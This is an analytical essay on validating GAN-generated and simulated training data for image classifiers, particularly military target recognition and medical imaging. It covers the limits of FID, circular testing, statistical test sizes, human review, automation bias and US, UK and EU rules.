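The FID compares only the means and covariances of Inception's features, so very different sets of images can get similar scores. *What FID Hides* (2026) adjusted the pixels of 512 images until these statistics matched those of real photographs. The images were visual noise, yet their FID was 24.7, better than that of held-out real photographs.

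A generator can get a misleadingly good Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) by accident. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that the Inception features used to compute FID are very close to the network's predictions of ImageNet classes. Matching the mix of predicted classes in generated images to that in real images lowered the FID substantially without improving the images. A FastGAN with ImageNet pretraining scored about as well as StyleGAN2, although people rated its images worse.

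*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison with human judgement. More than 1,000 paid participants made 207,000 judgements about whether an image was real or came from one of 41 generators. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and did about as well as GANs on faces, but GANs often had the better FID. This disagreement between FID and human judgement largely disappeared when the team replaced Inception with DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without labels. The change improves only the measurement of realism, however, and Stein and colleagues also found that no existing score reliably detects a generator that copies its training images.

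An earlier comparison, *HYPE* (2019), found a rank correlation of −0.029 between FID and human ratings, where −1 would be perfect agreement. This is much weaker evidence, because the study covered so few generators that even a correlation of 0.66 for another score was not statistically significant.

For training data, the more important comparison is with the accuracy of the downstream model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, saved a StyleGAN3 generator at ten stages of its training on photographs of eyes with glaucoma. At each stage they generated 75,921 images, added them to the real training set, and trained two classifiers to detect glaucoma. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which considers every pair of generators:

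$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in which the generator with the higher FID gave the better classifier, and $D$ is the number in which it gave the worse one. Since a low FID is supposed to be good, the ideal value is −1. The result was +0.69, which means that in about 38 of the 45 pairs formed by the ten generators, the one with the lower FID produced the worse classifier. The differences in FID were large, with the score falling from 176 to 17 over the ten stages.

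Six other scores gave almost the same ranking, including one that used a network pretrained on retinal images. For two sets of diffusion models, none of the seven scores was significantly related to the downstream results. Wu and colleagues suggest that the later GAN images may have been less varied, contained too few hard cases or matched their labels less well, but they did not establish the cause. The study covers two kinds of retinal image, and its main lesson is that the FID cannot replace a test on the task, not that a bad FID is desirable.

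The best score can also differ between classes. Kumarasinghe and colleagues generated 275,472 images of seven kinds of skin lesion and used each of 16 scores to select a training set. Selecting by FID gave the best classifier for vascular lesions, but for dermatofibroma, the rarest class with 92 real training images, it did no better than choosing at random. They then weighted the scores separately for each class according to how well each score had worked. This beat selection by FID by 0.014 to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1 for their main classifier, but did not improve a second one. The gain is small for the work involved, but their advice to check each class on held-out real data doesn't depend on it.

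A developer with few images may not be able to calculate the FID reliably. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, the calculation usually takes more than 50,000 images, and smaller samples can make the FID too high. The FID also relies on Inception, which was trained on ordinary photographs, and Huang and colleagues warn that methods for assessing optical images may be unreliable for radar.

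### Testing a model on its own generator's images

When real images are scarce, a developer may be tempted to set aside some of the generated images as a test set. This is circular, because the test images lack whatever the training images lack. Let $a$ be the share of real cases that the generator omits, $R_A$ the model's error on those cases, and $R_{\text{rest}}$ its error on everything else. Its true error is

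$$R = (1-a)\,R_{\text{rest}} + a\,R_A$$

but a generated test set can measure only $R_{\text{rest}}$, and only if its other images are accurate. Suppose the generator never draws camouflage netting, 5% of vehicles in the field have it, and the detector misses all of those and 2% of the rest. The generated test shows a miss rate of 2%, while the true rate is 6.9%. Generating a million more test images would estimate the 2% more precisely and leave the missing 4.9 points undetected.

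Testing a classifier on data from the generator that produced its training data measures what *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models* (2023) calls "internal consistency", and the result can be misleading. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (2023), van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar trained GANs on tables of data, such as medical records, rather than on images. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Over five datasets, the average AUC was 0.841 on data from the classifier's own generator and 0.738 on real data. On one artificial dataset of points in two rings, the generated test gave 0.819, although the classifier was really guessing, at 0.508. The generated test can also underestimate performance. For Covid-19 records, it gave 0.832, while the real test gave 0.912.

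Circular tests also favoured the wrong classifiers. Of seven types trained on generated prostate cancer records, logistic regression performed best on real data but ranked fourth on generated data. The type that ranked first on generated data was fourth on real data. Van Breugel and colleagues ranked the classifiers correctly by training several generators and testing each classifier on data from the others. This helps with errors that vary between generators, but all the generators learned from the same real records, so they would still share any gap in those records.

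Some evidence supports testing on generated images. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021), classifiers' accuracy on GAN images predicted their accuracy on real test images well, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 on one public dataset and 0.92 on another (1 would be perfect prediction). However, those classifiers were trained on real images, so they had not learned the generator's errors. The real test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment did not cover conditions missing from those collections.

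Simulated test images can also overstate a model's accuracy. The radar recogniser that Camus and colleagues tested in 2026 was about 94% accurate on simulated vehicles, compared with 87% on real measurements. The simulated test showed only about half the real error rate, even though they had used new viewing angles and ground surfaces and distorted the images to imitate the differences between simulated and real data.

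These tests are still useful for finding faults. On the same simulated images, recognisers trained with one type of ground scored 3.67 points lower on average when the ground changed. A developer can act on a failure like that immediately, but needs to confirm a pass on real data.

### A radar test that matched too well

A test on real images can also be too easy if the makers of the training images knew what the test images would show. This happened with SAMPLE, a public dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that pairs about 1,300 measured radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated versions. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022), the makers had 3D models of the actual vehicles measured, and used notes and photographs from the measurements to add the right equipment and turn movable parts to the right positions.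 They then shifted each measured image so that the vehicle was in exactly the same place as in the simulated one.

An army could not align the two images for an unknown vehicle, because alignment requires knowing which vehicle the measured image shows, which is what the recogniser is supposed to determine. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the match was also imperfect because the simulated backgrounds differed noticeably from the measured ones.

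Earlier researchers had trained recognisers on SAMPLE's simulated images and reported high accuracy on the measured ones. Camus and colleagues repeated the experiment with less favourable data. They first built a new training set with MOCEM, a radar simulator, using 3D models from the internet. The models had predictable errors. The bulldozer was 30 cm too long, several turrets pointed the wrong way, and a wooden log on an anti-aircraft vehicle had the radar properties of metal. When existing training methods did badly with the new set, the team returned to SAMPLE to find out why. They undid the alignment of its test images and added measured images of other variants of two vehicles.

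The table shows the best result from ten existing training methods. The last column is for training with small random shifts of the vehicle's position, which make alignment matter less.

| Simulated training images | Real test images | Best accuracy | With random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE | SAMPLE, aligned | 91% | Not tested |
| SAMPLE | Not aligned, extra variants | 49% | 66% |
| MOCEM | MSTAR, all viewing angles | 27% | 54% |

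The method that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20% with the MOCEM images. Training had gone smoothly in every case, so the developers would have had no warning without real images from outside the matched set.

The MOCEM result alone could mean that the simulator was bad, but the fall from 91% to 49% occurred with SAMPLE's own simulated images, and its 3D models still matched three quarters of the test vehicles. A new method that combined random variation with small distortions chosen to confuse the network also reached 75% with the MOCEM images. The group's later work kept the random variation and reached about 81% with the same simulator. These researchers work for the company that develops MOCEM, so they had an interest in showing that the simulator was not at fault, but the SAMPLE result supports them.

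They found a similar weakness in recognisers trained on real measurements. Accuracy on the T-72 tank was 93% when the training and test images showed the same variant, and 72% when they showed different ones. Testing on held-out images of a vehicle in the training set is therefore a poor substitute for testing on images of another vehicle of that type.

In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) studied how wrong a 3D model can be before it harms the recogniser. They moved the model's corner points by random amounts before simulating its radar images, to imitate a model based on a few photographs or uncertain intelligence. They also varied the proportions of measured and simulated training images, and tested whether adding noise or randomly switching off parts of the network helped. Their target was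 SLICY, an object made of simple radar reflectors, so it is possible to see which reflector the recogniser relies on. Because the errors in the 3D model are controlled, a developer can relate their size to the recogniser's accuracy, which is not possible with the accidental mistakes in the MOCEM models. However, random displacements differ from errors such as a missing fuel drum or a turret facing backwards, and SLICY is much simpler than a tank.

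### How many real images a test needs

The developer needs held-out real data for validation, and the shortage of real data was the reason for generating images. A little statistics shows how serious this is. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

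$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a developer has eight real images of a vehicle and keeps four for testing, four correct answers give almost no assurance that the model is reliable. Even 20 correct answers are consistent with a failure rate of 14%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs, and a developer with 3,000 real images of the target would have little need for a GAN.

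The trials must also be independent, which neighbouring frames of a video are not. A common approximation for $n$ images in groups of $m$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. If 3,000 frames show ten vehicles, with 300 frames of each and a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 20 independent trials. The bound is then back near 14%.

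Small tests are much more useful for exposing a bad model than for approving a good one. If a detector misses 20% of vehicles, the chance that it finds all 20 vehicles in a test is about 1%. Twenty real images would have been enough to expose the recognisers that scored 27% on MSTAR.

Developers must also not use the test images for any earlier decision, including the choice of generator and confidence threshold. Kumarasinghe and colleagues trained their generator on 8,012 real images, compared the scores on another 2,003, and kept the official test set for the final evaluation. Few developers of military systems would have enough real images to divide them this way.

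### Using a small number of real images well

**Subgroup tests.** An average can hide poor performance on one class. The MOCEM recogniser's 75% average included 96% for a self-propelled howitzer and 48% for the BRDM-2, a scout car. Van Breugel and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one generated dataset performed about as well overall as those trained on real data, but worse on most minority groups. But the statistical bound applies to each subgroup separately. Fokkinga and colleagues' 449 test photographs include about 30 of each vehicle type, so even a perfect score on one type would leave a bound of nearly 10% on the error rate.

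*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) argues for filling small subgroups with synthetic test data. However, a generator is likely to be least accurate where it had the fewest training examples.

**Finding the features that mislead the model.** A developer can also examine which parts of an image affect the detector's answer. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, used a method called SHAP to do this for vehicles in infrared images. It divides the image into $n$ regions and estimates the Shapley value of each region $i$:

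$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all regions, and $f(S)$ is the detector's score for a class when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value is the average change in the score when region $i$ appears, over all the orders in which the regions could be revealed. There are far too many orders to try them all, so the team used 1,000 random masks for each image.

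The real training images showed vehicles facing in two opposite directions, and the test images showed them roughly at right angles to these. Adding simulated images of the missing views raised the detector's mAP50 from 90.0 to 94.6, but it also confused some vehicles more often. The SHAP maps suggested that the detector mistook an SUV for the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, because it relied on the SUV's warm bonnet, which resembled the carrier's hot exhaust.

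The team made the simulated SUV's surface less shiny, and therefore more realistic, so that the detector would rely more on the vehicle's sides and rear. These mistakes fell from 57 to 24. For an anti-aircraft vehicle with a similar hot spot, they darkened the engine, which made the simulated image less realistic. Each change alone raised the score to 95.7, and both together raised it to 96.1. Since darkening the engine helped, an accurate synthetic feature can evidently harm training.

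The team calculated the maps on test images, so the last 1.5 points may overstate the gain on new footage. The method also relied on editing a 3D model. With a GAN, a developer who found a misleading hot spot would have to filter or correct the generated images, or retrain the generator.

If netting appears on 5% of vehicles, a developer who photographs vehicles at random needs about 1,200 pictures to get 60 with netting. A developer who puts nets on available vehicles needs only 60. If the model classified all 60 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for netted vehicles would fall to about 5%, provided the pictures are independent. To estimate the overall failure rate, the developer must then weight the failure rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs in the field. The T-72 results suggest how much the choice of test images matters, since testing on a different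 variant lowered accuracy by 22 points.

Camus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting a simulator and validating the recogniser than for training it. They reported similar accuracy in a blind test with different vehicles and a different radar. The team that made the training images had never seen the test data. This advice suits simulators better than GANs because GANs need real images for training.

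**Limits on permitted use.** If the evidence covers only some conditions, the developer can restrict the system to those. The developer can also restrict what the system reports. Camus and colleagues' best 2025 recogniser correctly identified 82% of T-62 tanks and 76% of T-72s, and most of its errors came from confusing the two. If it reported only "main battle tank" for either type, it would be right about 92% of the time. This restriction is sensible when the enemy uses both tanks, but not when an ally uses one of them.

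A limit on a system's use works only if someone can tell when the system is outside it. An operator can check the radar's angle, the type of sensor and usually the weather before relying on a detector. A ban on using the detector against unfamiliar camouflage is much harder to enforce, because the detector may give no sign that it has missed a vehicle.

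## Human validation: what reviewers can catch and what the rules require

Developers often answer doubts about training data by promising that people will check it. That check can be any of four tasks, each of which catches different flaws.

| Task | What the person can catch | What usually escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting generated images | Visible alterations and wrong labels | Omissions, and patterns too faint to see |
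| Comparing the dataset with the conditions of use | Omissions and wrong proportions | Errors within images, and conditions nobody thought to list |
| Approving a model for a stated use | Poor results on real data, whatever the cause | Conditions absent from the test |
| Supervising the model in operation | Some false detections | Objects the model misses without any warning |

To find an omission, such as the missing rear views of tanks, a reviewer has to count the views across the whole set and know which ones should be there, because no single image can show what the set lacks.

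### Telling generated images from real ones

Most people are poor at spotting a good GAN's output. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested 315 people on faces drawn from 400 real photographs and 400 StyleGAN2 images. Participants were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group learned the typical flaws of generated faces beforehand and received feedback after each answer, but reached only 59%. GANs draw faces best, so people would probably do better with street scenes or vehicles.

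Specialists also have trouble spotting GAN-generated content. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used GANs to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them, then asked three radiologists, who did not know about the tampering, to diagnose the scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and found none in 94% of the scans with a tumour removed. After the researchers explained the attack and gave them new scans, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of those with an added tumour and 87% of those with one removed. The study had only three readers, and a small edit inside a real scan is harder to spot than a wholly generated image.

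In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested 17 radiologists on X-rays, half of them made with ChatGPT. Only 41% noticed anything artificial before they learned the purpose of the study. Once they knew, they distinguished real X-rays from generated ones with an average accuracy of 75%. Reviewers evidently need to know that some images are generated, and even then they will miss many.

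Even reviewers who could perfectly distinguish real images from generated ones would learn little about the quality of the training data, because a downstream model needs images that match their labels. If a translator turns tanks into convincing trucks, or CycleGAN removes the tumour from a brain scan, the image may look real, but it no longer matches its label. Conversely, an image that nobody would mistake for a photograph can be useful for training. Mital and colleagues found that their detector improved when they darkened a simulated engine.

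People and networks also use different features to judge an image. Odunlami and colleagues' network, for example, could identify generated images that looked photographic to a person. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), has one paragraph on synthetic data. It advises developers to validate the data "from the perspective of the AI", because a model can rely on features that a person would not. Thales and Faculty, two companies that work on defence AI, also warn that a realistic appearance is not a reliable basis for trust, according to ADS Advance's *Thales and Faculty evaluate synthetic data assurance for Defence AI* (2026).

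Specialist reviewers would be more useful if developers asked them to name the vehicle and its viewing angle before showing them the label, which could influence their answer. For translated images, the reviewer should see the original alongside the result, since some alterations, like the invented loops of bowel, are visible only by comparison.

### What a sample can reveal

Nobody can look carefully at 50,000 images, so reviewers usually check a sample. If one image in 1,000 is flawed, the chance that a random sample of 500 contains no flawed image is

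$$(1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61$$

A perfect reviewer would therefore find no flawed images about 61% of the time, even though the full set contains about 50. The reviewer would need to sample about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed image, by the same calculation used for tests that produce no failures.

Real reviewers do worse, especially when flaws are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If an image reviewer also misses 30% of flaws, the chance of finding nothing in the sample of 500 rises to about 70%.

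Common flaws are much easier to find. If 5% of the images are wrong, a careful reviewer of 60 random images has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Inspection can therefore catch, with little effort, a generator that has gone badly wrong, such as the infrared editor that moved vehicles out of their boxes.

Whether a rare flaw matters depends on where it occurs. Fifty bad images scattered among 50,000 would probably do little harm. But if those 50 are the only images of vehicles under camouflage netting, and the generator has drawn the netting wrongly in all of them, everything a model learns about netting from the generated set will be wrong. A random sample of 500 images has a 61% chance of including none of the 50, while a reviewer who asked to see the netted vehicles would notice the flaw in the first image. Sampling a fixed number of images from each important condition is therefore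 much better than sampling the whole set at random, provided somebody can find the images for each condition.

### When reviewers reject rare but true cases

A reviewer who removes anything that looks odd can also make the dataset worse. During the war in Ukraine, crews welded improvised metal cages over their tanks' turrets. A reviewer who had never seen such a cage could easily mistake it for a generator error and delete the image.

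The table shows an invented example with 1,000 generated images. The reviewer rejects 80% of the flawed images, half of the rare but correct ones and 2% of the ordinary ones.

| Kind of image | Before review | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and correct | 950 | 19 | 931 |
| Rare but correct | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Flawed | 30 | 24 | 6 |

The share of flawed images falls from 3% to 0.6%, but the share of rare cases also falls, from 2% to about 1%, and more than half of the 53 rejected images had nothing wrong with them. This is the same sampling bias that reduces variety when developers repeatedly train generators on selected images.

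As a precaution, the developer can let reviewers reject an image only if they can name the error, such as a missing wheel or a shadow on the wrong side. If a reviewer can say only that an image looks strange, a second specialist would compare it with real photographs. The developer can also record the rejection rate for each condition. If reviewers reject 2% of ordinary tanks and half of those with cages, the developer has to find out whether the generator draws cages badly or the reviewers don't know what the cages look like.

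### Comparing the dataset with the conditions of use

To find omissions, reviewers need a list of what the dataset should contain, and the list must come from outside the dataset. If a developer derives it from the 500 real photographs, it will have the same gaps. Drone crews, radiologists or test drivers can name conditions that no one photographed.

Such a list grows quickly. Fifteen vehicle types, eight viewing directions, three kinds of weather, and netting or no netting make $15 \times 8 \times 3 \times 2 = 720$ combinations. A set of 50,000 generated images averages 69 per combination, so an empty combination is a clear sign of an omission. The 500 real photographs average fewer than one per combination, so many combinations have no real image to compare with the generated ones. Specialists must decide which combinations matter enough to justify collecting more real photographs.

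Reviewers should count what the images show, not what the developer requested, because a count of requests would not have revealed that FLUX tends to generate frontal views.

Developers do not always want synthetic data to match real-world proportions. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that they may need to over-represent rare classes so that the model learns them. Mantellassi, in *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, adds that military planners may want synthetic data because it shows situations without precedent. A reviewer cannot judge such data by how closely it resembles past recordings, and has to ask whether the situation is plausible and whether the images show it correctly.

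### A procedure for release

The steps below put the four tasks in order. "Strong" support means experiments show what goes wrong when a developer skips the step. "Partial" means experiments support the reason for the step but have not tested the step itself. "Judgement" means the step is sensible, and sometimes officially required, but its benefit has not been measured.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence | What stops release | Support |
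|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the use | The organisation that will use the model | A list of conditions, each with a maximum error rate | A condition for which nobody will set a limit | Judgement |
| 2. Lock away real test data | An independent test team, before the generator is trained | Recordings of other vehicles, patients or places | Overlap with the training data | Strong |
| 3. Record origins | The data manager | The source of each image and label | Images of unknown origin | Judgement |
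| 4. Compare the dataset with the list | Specialists in the subject | Counts of what the images show | A required condition with no correct images | Partial |
| 5. Inspect images from each condition | Specialists who have not seen the labels | Wrong labels and named errors | A repeated error that the developer has not corrected | Partial |
| 6. Train with and without generated images | The developer | Results on other real images, outside the locked test | A loss in any critical class | Strong |
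| 7. Run the locked test | The independent test team | An upper bound on the error rate for each condition | A bound above the limit from step 1 | Strong |
| 8. Test the operators | Human-factors specialists | Trials that include deliberate model errors | Operators who accept too many errors | Partial |
| 9. Approve the stated use | A named official outside the development team | All the results so far | Any unresolved failure | Judgement |
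| 10. Monitor the model in use | The operating unit | Random scenes, including ones with no detections | Errors above the limit, which lead to withdrawal | Partial |

The case for step 2 is the strongest. Accuracy on the SAMPLE radar images fell sharply when the test matched the training data less closely, and in van Breugel and colleagues' experiments, tests on generated data favoured the wrong classifiers. An outside supplier should not have the test data either. Under US guidance for federal purchases, agencies should run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot access, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

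Direct evidence also supports step 6, since FastGAN's images made a pet classifier worse and translated night scenes made traffic light detection worse. If generated images don't help, the developer can leave them out and use only the real ones.

Bau and colleagues showed that counting objects can expose omissions, but they used software to do it. Experiments also show that altered images and misplaced boxes can harm a detector. No one has measured how much human reviewers reduce errors in the finished model by counting objects or by checking images and boxes.

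Many developers would fail at step 7 because they have too few real images of some conditions to bring the upper bound below the limit. The official in step 9 can then remove those conditions from the permitted use, wait for more real data, or refuse the model. Raising the limit after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of the test. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that the uncertainty will be too great in some applications, and that developers must not use AI in them.

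Step 10 includes scenes with no detections because a missed object leaves no alert for anyone to review. A unit that checks only the model's detections will find false alarms but learn very little about the objects the model misses.

### The operator as a safeguard

Having a person make the final decision reduces the harm from weak training data only if that person notices the model's errors. People often trust a machine's advice over other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias, so they may miss those errors.

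*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. They also followed about 65% of the aid's wrong recommendations, although accurate gauges in front of them showed otherwise.

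The silent failures are the closest parallel to omission. A detector that never learned about netted vehicles draws no box around one, so the operator has nothing to question. Let $m$ be the share of vehicles the detector misses, and assume that the operator accepts all its correct detections. If the operator then overlooks 41% of the missed vehicles, as the students overlooked unannounced events, the pair misses

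$$0.41\,m$$

With $m$ at 10%, the operator and detector together miss 4.1% of vehicles, while an operator working alone at the students' unaided rate would miss 3%. Adding the detector increases the number of missed vehicles unless the detector itself misses fewer than about 7%. If the operator stayed as alert as when working alone, the pair would miss 0.3%.

These figures are illustrative, because reading a gauge is much easier than finding a vehicle in drone footage. An unaided operator might miss far more than 3%, which would make even a mediocre detector worth having. Nobody could watch 100,000 drone feeds a month unaided, either. But netting that hides a vehicle from the detector may also hide it from the operator.

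Experience only partly protects reviewers from automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
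| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given wrong suggestions, the most experienced group resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. A weapon's operator may also have only seconds to decide.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators worse at catching errors.

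Operators are better safeguards when they have time to decide, the authority to refuse, and information that did not come from the model, such as a second sensor or a report from someone nearby. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends identifying alternative sources of information where AI advises an operator. It also wants operator training to include difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system. Telling them which conditions had few real images in the model's training data would also help, if they can recognise those conditions.

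### The American directive and its pending update

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the software, test the system under realistic conditions, and show that it works against an adversary who adapts. The directive also calls for auditable data sources, but it has no separate rule for synthetic data.

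Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are generally exempt. A recogniser that is trained on GAN images and only points out targets might therefore not need this approval, even though automation bias may lead operators to accept most of its suggestions. The testing requirements would still apply.

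In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews afterwards. The update has been due since September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, argues for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That change would matter more for generated training data than a new definition of a drone, because flaws in the data end up in the recognition software.

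Congress has concentrated on human control. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A rule on who authorises force does not ensure that that person has good information.

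Written requirements also need people to enforce them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects examined included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage. The office that oversees the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The GAO also listed training on flawed data among the concerns that prompted its separate review of 13 federal AI purchases.

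### The British directive

JSP 936 is more specific about data. The latest public version is 1.1, from November 2024, and the UK Ministry of Defence undertakes to review it at least every two years. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, so the wording of each point matters:

- **Data.** Developers must keep separate training, test and verification data and must record where all of it came from. Where possible, they should collect the verification data separately. They should also show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
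- **Testing.** Tests must cover all the conditions in which the system will operate, including realistic extreme cases. Developers must also demonstrate safe behaviour outside those conditions.
- **Use.** The approved conditions must be clear to users, who must monitor both the surroundings and the system's performance. A specialist should make additional checks when the system supports important or risky decisions.
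- **Synthetic data.** Developers should take care to validate it from the perspective of the AI.

The only provision specific to synthetic data is therefore a recommendation, and the directive gives no method for following it. A developer could reasonably comply by training models with and without the generated images and comparing them on real data. The compulsory rules on separation, provenance and testing also cover generated images. But the separation rule alone would not stop a developer from splitting one generator's output into training and verification sets. Both sets would then lack whatever the generator leaves out, and only the recommendation on separate collection addresses that directly.

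The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Part 2, which contains the practical guidance, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a tool developed with the British defence laboratory Dstl. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the work of the Responsible AI Senior Officer that each defence organisation has. When Britain uses AI or data from another country, this officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. This requirement would presumably apply to models trained on Ukraine's battlefield images.

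According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for "meaningful human control", American policy calls for appropriate human judgement, and NATO's principles require appropriate judgement and care and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies how many real images a test needs.

### European law and the car industry's specification

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also consider the system's intended setting and identify gaps in the data. Data from a generator that omitted rear views could breach these requirements. Article 14 requires human oversight and explicitly mentions automation bias.

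The article mentions synthetic data once, in a provision that allows developers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. The Act thus treats synthetic data as a way to protect privacy and has no special test of its quality.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 10 imposes no duty on the maker of a purely military target recogniser. It also does not apply directly to most car systems, which come under separate vehicle-approval laws. It does apply to many medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for such products until August 2028.

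The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Under the specification, a dataset has its own requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance, much like a safety-related component. The specification also calls for a safety analysis, in which engineers look for ways that errors or gaps in the dataset could cause dangerous behaviour. For GAN images, they would have to consider omissions and alterations whether or not a clause named them.

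### Whether synthetic data needs its own rules

Mantellassi reports that experts from industry, universities and international organisations at a UNIDIR seminar in October 2024 reached no consensus on whether synthetic data needs dedicated rules. At the time, no legislation dealt specifically with synthetic data, and no international standard covered how to generate it or judge its quality, although ISO and the engineering body IEEE had begun work on standards.

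Supporters of new rules point out that synthetic data can make a model inaccurate or unsafe just as real data can, while some existing rules may not cover it. Data-protection law, for instance, depends on whether data are personal, which can be unclear for synthetic records. Synthetic data also adds another group of people, often at an outside company, between the original recordings and the finished model, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an error. Supporters propose, among other things, clearly labelling synthetic data and recording how it was made.

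Others see synthetic data as a useful way to comply with existing rules, since it can let developers share information without exposing real people or military secrets. They also argue that bias, poor traceability and unreliable data are old problems, so governments should first apply the principles they have. Detailed military guidelines might be premature, because good practice is still developing and a dataset suitable for one purpose may be irresponsible to use for another.

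The two sides are closer than they appear, since both want a record of where the data came from and neither relies on a single quality score for every use. The argument against rigid guidelines is persuasive against a required FID or a fixed share of generated images, because neither reliably predicts how a model will perform. It is much weaker against a requirement to test on real data that neither the generator nor the model has used. That test works for any kind of generator, and a ministry could add the requirement to an existing directive in one sentence.

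Mantellassi leaves a further problem, the trade in synthetic datasets, to future research. A company could sell generated images of military vehicles to buyers who would never get access to the original recordings, and governments have not settled whether export controls should cover such images. Secrecy also makes validation harder, because buyers cannot check what the generator left out without seeing the originals.
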